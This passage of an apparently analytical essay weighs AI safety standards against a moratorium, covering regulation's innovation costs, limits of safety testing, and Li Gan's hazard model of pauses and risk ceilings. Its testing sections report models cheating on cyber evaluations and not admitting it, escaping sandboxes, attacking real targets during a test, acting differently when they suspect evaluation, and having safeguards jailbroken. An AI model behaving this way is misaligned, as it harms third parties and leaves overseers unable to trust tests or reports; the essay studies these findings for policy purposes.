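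They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. Their example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and officials later abandoned. By their account, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details, but no company the rule covered objected to the basic idea.

Detailed rules can quickly become obsolete. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, so that it could revise the definition without a new statute.

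Their plan depends on officials recognising when to stop preparing and start regulating, and on the preparation being finished by then. The essay appeared in April 2026, and by November Bullock already supported many of Amodei's stricter proposals. If governments still lack the means to assess models, they may have to regulate before they are ready, which radical optionality was meant to prevent.

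### What comparable laws did to innovation

No earlier law closely resembles a safety standard for frontier AI, but economists have studied several that raised the cost of new products.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law, took effect in May 2018. The study found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around then and that the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40%, so the apps that were never released probably included some that would have succeeded.

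The researchers had no untouched market for comparison, because the GDPR affected developers around the world. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google caused much of the disappearance by removing outdated and low-quality apps. The number of apps in Google's store fell by 116,654 in a single day almost two months before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable collapse. This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR caused apps to leave, but is less of a problem for the claim that it reduced the number of new apps, since entry also fell by about half in Apple's store. Entry began to fall before the law took effect, which could mean that developers were preparing for it or that both markets were slowing for another reason.

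App developers are also a poor guide to frontier AI companies. A hobbyist with one app had to comply with the GDPR, whereas California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Exempting small firms spares them much of the harm, but it gives a firm just below the threshold a reason not to grow.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, measures this effect in France, where a company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council, appoint a union representative and meet other labour rules. The share of firms that innovate dips just below 50 employees. When demand grew in their export markets, firms generally innovated more, but those just under the threshold responded much less. The paper estimates that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough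 to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

The loss was confined to minor improvements. Firms near the threshold did not file fewer patents for radical inventions, perhaps because a big success is worth the extra rules. An AI developer with revenue of $490 million would probably not stay small just to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it might hesitate to grow if crossing the threshold meant a long wait for approval.

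There is good evidence from medicine for the complaint about queues. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than later entrants. Those figures imply waits of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for later ones. Stern estimates that the extra delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be the first entrant.

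Frontier developers could be pioneers with almost every model, and an extra seven months could erase a company's lead. But Stern found that approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, and that they shortened considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the delay apparently came from not knowing what the regulator would accept, so an agency could reduce it by settling its tests before developers submit their models. Such tests are harder to design for an AI system than for a heart device, because nobody yet knows how to measure the AI system's dangers.

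### New drugs after 1962

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and he estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

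The raw comparison makes the change look more sudden than it was. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman blames the law for the later shortage because his statistical model, fitted to only 15 years of data, predicted a recovery to about 41 a year without it. Chemists might also have already made the easier discoveries, which would have kept the number low regardless of the law.

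A comparison with Britain provides a partial check on Peltzman's estimate, since British companies faced the same scientific limits. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This relative fall of 54% suggests a large effect, though it is smaller than the 66% fall that Peltzman's model implies for the later period. He thought the British comparison understated the damage because the American law also discouraged British companies that wanted to sell in the United States.

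The implications for AI safety are less clear. The 1962 law added proof of effectiveness and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's review, but the agency could already reject a drug that its maker had not shown to be safe. It had used that power to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. The 41.5 drugs a year before 1962 therefore came from an industry that already faced safety reviews with a deadline. The proposed AI standards also concern danger rather than usefulness, and OpenAI's plan includes a deadline. Peltzman's results count more against open-ended reviews and expanding demands for proof than against safety reviews as such. He left the law's effects on drug safety to a separate study.

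### What AI laws have cost so far

Most figures for the cost of AI law are forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on having it verified. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate covers uses such as screening job applicants, not the training of frontier models. The EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk uses, so nobody can yet compare the forecast with what companies actually spend under the full law.

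The postponement shows that companies and governments worried about the burden, but not how large it was. Medical devices again give reason for caution, because until 2026 the claim that delays under the EU's device rules reduce innovation relied largely on manufacturers' self-reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. One newer study uses an economic model to explain how delay could reduce investment, but its result is still an estimate.

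California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Winter and Bullock think such laws place little burden on frontier developers because they require documents similar to those the developers already published voluntarily. Developers have continued to release more capable models since January, which fits this view, although nobody knows what they would have released without the law. However, a law that mostly copies existing practice may not make companies much safer.

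Stricter laws would cost more because the precautions they require are expensive, as OpenAI found with its extra monitoring in August. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman has acknowledged the "significant costs" of monitoring and safety cases but says slower progress will be "well worth" them. Any company that took the same precautions would bear those costs with or without a law, so a law would mainly add costs for companies that would not otherwise take them.

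### A more expensive model or no new model

A binding standard adds to the cost of each model it covers. Medical devices give a rough idea of the possible scale. Rogers cites average costs of $24 million for the FDA's middle level of review and $75 million for its strictest. If a frontier model cost $75 million to approve, that would be 15% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but less than 0.4% for one earning $20 billion. Legislators can exempt smaller firms or subsidise their tests, and a developer can decide whether a model is still worth releasing after paying for approval.

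A moratorium does not leave developers that choice. If it blocks a low-risk model that would have earned $10 billion, the company and its customers lose the whole benefit for as long as the moratorium lasts. Exempting small firms would help them less than it would under a standard, because many build products on larger companies' models and would have no better ones to buy. They could still find new uses for the existing models, so innovation would not stop altogether. The studies of apps, devices and drugs cannot show how large the loss would be, because the laws in those studies made new products more expensive or slower to reach the market but did not forbid a whole generation of them.

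Supporters of a moratorium accept the loss of innovation to avoid a catastrophe. Supporters of standards want to try standards first because they would hold back less innovation than a moratorium, provided the safety tests work. This difference shrinks as standards become stricter.

### Whether rules can increase trust

Supporters of regulation reply that good rules can help an industry grow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, while unclear liability can paralyse companies. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, likewise says it is good for businesses to know "what the rules of the road are". The government's sudden action against Anthropic's models in June showed that a lightly regulated industry can be unpredictable.

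The evidence that clear rules help companies is stronger than the evidence that strict rules win customers' trust. Stern's finding about published guidelines shows that clear requirements can shorten delays. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental law, and one review he cites found that such laws generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is a reason to doubt that regulation always cripples an industry, but it does not show that customers buy more AI when the law is stricter.

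Peltzman considered a similar possibility for drugs. If FDA approval had made doctors more confident in new drugs, demand might have risen by more than the cost of compliance, and companies would have introduced more of them, but they introduced fewer. Rogers also found that lighter rules brought new firms into the device market, which one wouldn't expect if strict approval mainly encouraged entry by building confidence. AI could be different, since a hospital or bank may be unable to judge a model's safety for itself and might value an outside assessment more than a doctor choosing between familiar kinds of drug does. To test this, researchers would have to compare adoption under strict and light rules, but the strict rules are too new for a good comparison.

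## Whether safety tests are good enough to base a law on

A hospital or regulator that relies on an outside assessment of a model is relying on the tests behind it. If those tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, meeting a standard based on them is no evidence that a model is safe, and the case for stopping development becomes stronger.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Behaviour tests measure whether it breaks rules when doing so would help it finish a task. Safeguard tests measure how much effort a user needs to get forbidden help from it. A regulator needs all three, because a model that could help design a weapon may still be fit for sale if its safeguards stop users from getting that help.

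Finding a danger in a safety test proves more than failing to find one. A model that breaks into a realistic test network can probably break into real ones. If it fails to break in, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Evaluators who run *n* independent tests and see no safety failures can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,800 clean tests, a model could still fail as often as once in 600 uses. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble how people later use the model.

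### What a model can do

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had announced the original version a month earlier. AISI limited its tests to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), a limit that a well-funded attacker would not have to follow. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do.

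Tests can also overstate a model's ability when evaluators miss cheating. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the evaluators asked about it, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

Biology is harder to test than hacking, because a model can answer written questions well and still be little help in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly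 assigned 77 of them to use frontier models with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Opponents of regulation could fairly cite this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, at least for those models. But the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

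Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

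The trial's other weakness is its age. Its newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Almost eight months passed between the start of the trial and its publication, so a law requiring such a trial before every release would delay each model by months.

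Shorter trials are possible. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An agency could repeat such a test for each new model. But the pilot covered only one programming task, and nobody can compress weeks of laboratory work into a day.

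Developers therefore fill the gaps with expert judgment. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic asked teams to attempt difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological danger. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what result would have reached the threshold. A company can manage with a vague threshold in its own policy, but vagueness would be a serious fault in a law, because a developer could not tell in advance what counted as a failure and a court could not easily check the regulator's decision.

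### Models that outgrow the tests

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

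One problem is a shortage of difficult tasks. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This makes estimates very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a law had applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, nobody could have said whether it covered Opus 4.6.

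New tasks are slow to make because people must first attempt them to show how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Frontier developers can afford this, but spending more would not help a person finish a task faster. At METR's rate, the models' time horizon grows about tenfold a year, so evaluators might need 270-hour tasks next year. One person would need almost seven weeks to finish such a task, during which the models' time horizon would grow by about a third.

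Evaluators cannot yet rely on AI to design their tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some critics think the tests exaggerate what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators favour tasks a computer can mark automatically, while real work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These figures imply a much shorter time horizon than 27 hours, although the tasks and possibly the models were different. If Naam is right, a legal threshold based on benchmarks could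 restrict models before they are dangerous. But average performance at work is a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker can choose the tasks a model does best.

Better access helps evaluators, but others may be unable to check their conclusions. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed about 80% of the increase to AI assistance. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions by the time AI assistance gave it two years of progress in one, and that range is too wide to show whether it had reached that point. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment more than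 they should. A regulator would need the unredacted version, and Anthropic's own legislative framework proposes this kind of access for outside evaluators.

### Good behaviour in a test

Behaviour tests matter most for loss of control, because a capable model is much less dangerous if it reliably stays within its limits. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could finish most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox:

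| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These rates were measured under strong temptation, so they do not mean that Mythos 5.2 would break out in 3% of ordinary tasks. The drop from 39% is still large. It could be a real success for Anthropic's training, but it could also mean that newer models are better at recognising a test.

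The second explanation is plausible because models now often suspect they are being tested. AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. This means that evaluators rarely saw how the model acts when the thought does not arise. It does not mean that 96% of the results were false, because a model that considers the possibility may still reject it, or may behave the same either way.

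Anthropic's own measure is stricter. Reviewers with tools for reading a model's internal activity scored its test transcripts. A high score meant the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 scored high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the 3.1% for evaluation awareness.

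Among the older models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored almost the same for awareness, at 36% and 35%, yet Mythos 5.1 left its sandbox about six times as often. Something besides awareness, such as a difference in training, probably contributed to that gap. This evidence is weak, however, because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests.

Models' awareness that they are being tested can make a test nearly useless without making it look broken. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that safe models always pass. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%, even though nearly the same models pass in both cases.

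A model that thinks a situation is artificial may also behave worse. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI recreated the test in simulation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if researchers asked, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues conclude in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe nothing is real.

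Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator would face the same question whenever scores improved. It could safely block a model that failed a behaviour test, but it would need other evidence before approving one that passed.

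Some of that evidence could come from watching models in use. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this is getting harder too. Many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### How long safeguards hold

Evaluators can test safeguards more directly by attacking them as a criminal would. AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safety rules generally. Finding one once took them minutes, but it took several hours for a later generation of models, about 40 times as long, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass every system they tested in some way. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 frontier systems, so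 the weakness is not limited to one company.

A figure in hours suits a legal standard because an agency could set a minimum and raise it as defences improve. But the figure would measure only the attacks that AISI's staff thought of, and an outsider might find a quicker one the next day. Safeguards on a public product also don't control a stolen model, or one that misbehaves inside the company that made it.

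The regulator would also need to count the harmless requests that safeguards block, since a developer can stop every attack by blocking every request. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the protection is equally strong, which an outside evaluator could check by attacking both versions.

### What proof means for aircraft and medicines

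The Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate by testing would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so engineers calculate it instead. If an aeroplane has three independent hydraulic systems and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during an hour of flight, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. The calculation works because manufacturers know how often the parts fail and can check that one failure will not cause another.

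AI developers have neither advantage. They can put several protections around a model, but they do not know how often each would fail against a system more capable than any they have tested. The failures may also be linked, because a model clever enough to defeat one protection may be able to defeat the rest, so developers cannot calculate the chance that all of them fail by multiplying the individual failure rates.

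Developers therefore describe risk in words rather than failure rates. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models and its own tests, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The report is candid, but it doesn't give the kind of failure rate that an aviation inspector could check and that a risk ceiling would require.

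Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors often cannot predict a drug's effects from its chemistry and have to test it on people. Randomised trials show whether a drug works, but they miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. Regulators accept this risk because they can monitor the drug after it goes on sale and withdraw it if patients fall ill.

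That system relies on conditions AI does not fully meet. A drug stays the same after approval and cannot recognise a trial, and a rare reaction injures one patient at a time. With AI, a new model may within months replace the one that evaluators tested. Monitoring models and withdrawing dangerous ones would still work against many harms, including most fraud and some cyberattacks, but not against an event that left nobody able to withdraw the model, which is the case supporters of a moratorium care about most.

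### How much evidence a law should need

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition from the expert panel that Yoshua Bengio leads, attributes it partly to capabilities advancing quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. By the time the Hong trial's researchers published their findings, for example, developers had already released stronger models.

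In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that requiring strong evidence before any regulation can delay all regulation. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Harms that have already happened and are easy to count will meet the standard, but new harms, or those that only the companies can study, will not. They add that industries have used the same demand to delay regulation before, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s.

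Their warning is strongest when the company that would be regulated also holds the evidence. For example, an opponent of regulation could ask for proof that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research when Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence. The argument is less helpful for deciding how little evidence is enough.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, like Bommasani and colleagues, want the first rules to produce evidence. Many companies could accept such rules. OpenAI says the law should require AI laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. A law could also require an estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour, which cheema asks of Anthropic. The burden of these rules is small compared with the risk, so a government can justify them on weak evidence and then use the results to decide on stricter ones.

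Opponents of regulation can reply that reporting rules tend to lead to heavier ones. Supporters of a moratorium have a more serious objection: the results may come too late. Krueger himself now wants an indefinite halt. Rules meant to produce evidence work best when legislators say beforehand what they will do about particular findings, because otherwise they can respond to every alarming result by commissioning another study.

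### Findings that would favour a standard or a halt

Different test results would support different policies:

| Finding | Policy it favours |
|---|---|
| Test results predict how models behave in ordinary use, and outside evaluators can reproduce them | Standard |
| Models behave equally well whether or not they suspect a test | Standard |
| Safeguards hold for longer than a developer needs to notice an attack and stop it | Standard |
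| A model that passed its tests causes grave harm in use, and nobody can explain why the tests missed it | Halt |
| A model has concealed an ability that could cause irreversible harm | Halt |
| Developers build new models faster than anyone can test them, and would not wait for the results | Halt, or pacing strict enough to let evaluators catch up |

Some findings would justify a response narrower than a moratorium. If evaluators showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its safeguards failed easily, a regulator could block that model. The regulator would have reason to stop the whole industry only if nobody knew how to build better safeguards, or if rivals were about to release equally dangerous models without any.

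Existing evidence supports binding rules on cyberattacks and safeguards better than rules on loss of control. Evaluators can watch a model break into a test network and measure how long an attack on its safeguards takes. For loss of control, they depend heavily on behaviour tests, and nobody has shown how well these tests predict a model's behaviour when it does not suspect it is being tested. A standard could still require these tests because a failure would be informative, but a pass should not be enough for approval.

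Poor tests would also complicate a moratorium. A government can start one by counting training operations, without measuring danger. But if the moratorium is to last until development is safe, someone must eventually judge whether it is. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on agreement among experts that alignment methods work, and those experts would need better tests than they have now.

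## Whether extra time would make AI safer

A moratorium or slowdown would give researchers more time to develop better tests and better ways of controlling AI systems. But the danger from existing systems would continue during that time, so a delay would make people safer only if the research achieved enough to outweigh the extra exposure to that danger.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

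An AI system in use could cause a catastrophe at any time, so the risk from it grows the longer people run it. Training a stronger system carries a separate risk, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. This risk depends on how far developers advance. If they take two years over an advance instead of one, the risk from the advance stays the same, but the risk from use grows because people run the systems for twice as long.

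Hazards from successive months add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is P = 1 − exp(−H), where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. Suppose that an advance adds 0.10 to H however long it takes, and that the systems in use add 0.01 a month. If the advance takes 10 months, H is 0.20 and the chance of a catastrophe is 18%. If it takes 20 months, H is 0.30 and the chance is 26%. If safety researchers used the 20-month schedule to halve both hazards, H would be 0.15 and the chance 14%, which is lower than on the 10-month schedule.

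In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study this trade-off for technology as a whole. They find that if risk comes only from the technology people already have, slower progress never reduces total risk, because people spend longer at each dangerous level of technology and still have to pass through all of them. They give the example of a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924, after which life might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

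Where progress itself creates the risk, the effect of slowing down depends on how much the risk rises with speed. If doubling the speed exactly doubles the monthly risk, the total stays the same, because the risky period lasts half as long. If it more than doubles the monthly risk, slowing down helps even if nobody learns anything from the extra time. AI development could plausibly work this way, since hurried developers have less time to notice that something is wrong.

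Unlike a slowdown, a permanent halt would prevent the later steps in AI development, so it is the safest policy if all the risk comes from further progress. If existing systems are dangerous too, their risk continues for as long as people run them. Governments could order companies to withdraw a dangerous AI system, but most moratorium proposals would let existing systems stay in use.

The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This argument concerns speeding up or slowing down all technologies together, so it counts less against a moratorium on AI alone. Vaccines and computer security could still improve during a halt to frontier AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept risk-reduction measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress, and they say they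 are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies.

A delay would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help with. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity survive the dangers of synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons. It favours differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. On that view, a government that delayed AI should also spend more on defences against engineered diseases.

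### Li Gan's model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much safer a delay could make AI under one set of assumptions. He starts from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical case of an 18-month transition at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If that probability equals 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, then H is ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving H would reduce the probability to 50%.

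Gan assumes that half of this hazard comes from time and half from progress, and that three quarters of it falls in the last three months, when capabilities grow fastest. At full speed, a company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. The safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later hazards by the same proportion.

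He then asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the hazard in any month and to delay no capability by more than 12 months, since a longer delay might let a rival country catch up. He sets the cap at 0.0492 for three companies together, or a chance of about 4.8% a month.

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average.
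2. To bring the hazard under the ceiling, researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (Gan's unrounded figure).
4. The companies have 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

The two promises are therefore compatible if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive (17.2 ÷ 30), the research would take more than 30 months, and no rule could keep both promises. Even 57% might not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

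Gan also describes a plan that would keep both promises if safety research were at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The companies do only safety research for the first 12 months, then develop AI at the original pace, a year late. Their computing power doubles every six months, so by then they need only 12.5% of it to match the original pace and can use the rest for safety research. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of a catastrophe, compared with 75% in the original full-speed case.

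Under the plan, customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small because most of the value comes late in the period, when the systems are better and computing power is more plentiful, but customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could last that long without revenue, and Gan's model does not explain how they would keep buying computing power. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a milder plan, which starts with 7.5 months of safety research, reduces five-year value by 4.1% and also leaves a risk of about 8%.

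A 12-month pause would also help a great deal if companies used it for safety research. If they moved the computing power for capability research into safety research at the start, and later resumed at the original pace, the risk would fall to 15%, although the hazard would still exceed the monthly ceiling near the end. If they spent the pause entirely on serving customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest option, the risk would fall only to about 63%. A moratorium that stops training without arranging for safety research could therefore lose most of its benefit.

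### Judgments behind the numbers

The AI Futures Project offered its figures as an example, and none of these inputs is a measurement. It guessed that safety rules could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The cumulative hazard would have to fall from 1.386 to 0.511, so each month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

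The model cannot be evidence that a pause would work, because its productivity estimate comes from someone's opinion that a pause would work. It is more useful for estimating what would happen if that opinion were wrong.

Many people would also start from a risk lower than 75%. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. When he starts from 25%, 10% or 5%, he again finds a minimum productivity of 57%, because he lowers the ceiling along with the starting risk. If a regulator kept the original ceiling, a lower starting risk would make the two promises easier to keep.

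### Fixing the risk or fixing the delay

Everyone knows when a pause of fixed length will end, but not how safe AI development will be when it resumes. A risk ceiling limits the danger in each month, though nobody can predict how long companies will need to meet it. The table gives Gan's results for a 12-month pause with safety research and for his monthly ceiling, at different levels of research productivity. In each row, the risk at full speed is 75%.

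| Productivity of safety research | Delay with a pause | Total risk with a pause | Delay with a ceiling | Total risk with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 12 months | 20% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half of that | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter of that | 12 months | 54% | 52 months | 95% |

In this case, the pause leaves more risk than the 15% given earlier, mainly because there is less time for safety research. When the companies resume, they use the full share of their enlarged computing power and catch up.

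The ceiling does surprisingly badly in this simulation because companies slow down only when the hazard reaches the limit, and then spend many months close to it. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a total risk of 77%. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of its four options, but by this calculation a ceiling could be worse than no rule if safety research is weak.

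That result depends on how companies comply. Gan's plan with an 8% risk meets the same ceiling because the companies do their safety research before they need it. A regulator could limit the cumulative hazard as well as the monthly one, but companies would still have to finish the research before the deadline.

If safety research achieves nothing, companies could never lawfully build the final system under the ceiling, and the rule would become an indefinite moratorium. Rules that divide up computing power would let development continue, but could make it more dangerous. Gan's version limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research is as productive as assumed, this reduces the risk from 75% to about 16%. If the research achieves nothing, the limit raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous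 systems and gain no protection. In that case, a rule allowing companies to use only older models for AI research raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the systems in use are most dangerous.

### What is known about the productivity of safety research

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The only evidence is indirect. Sandbox escapes fell from 39% of test scenarios with Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, more than three halvings within a year. If the risk of losing control had fallen as fast, Gan's assumption might be too cautious. But some of the fall may have come from models recognising the tests, and a lower score on one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence of the risk from a far more capable system.

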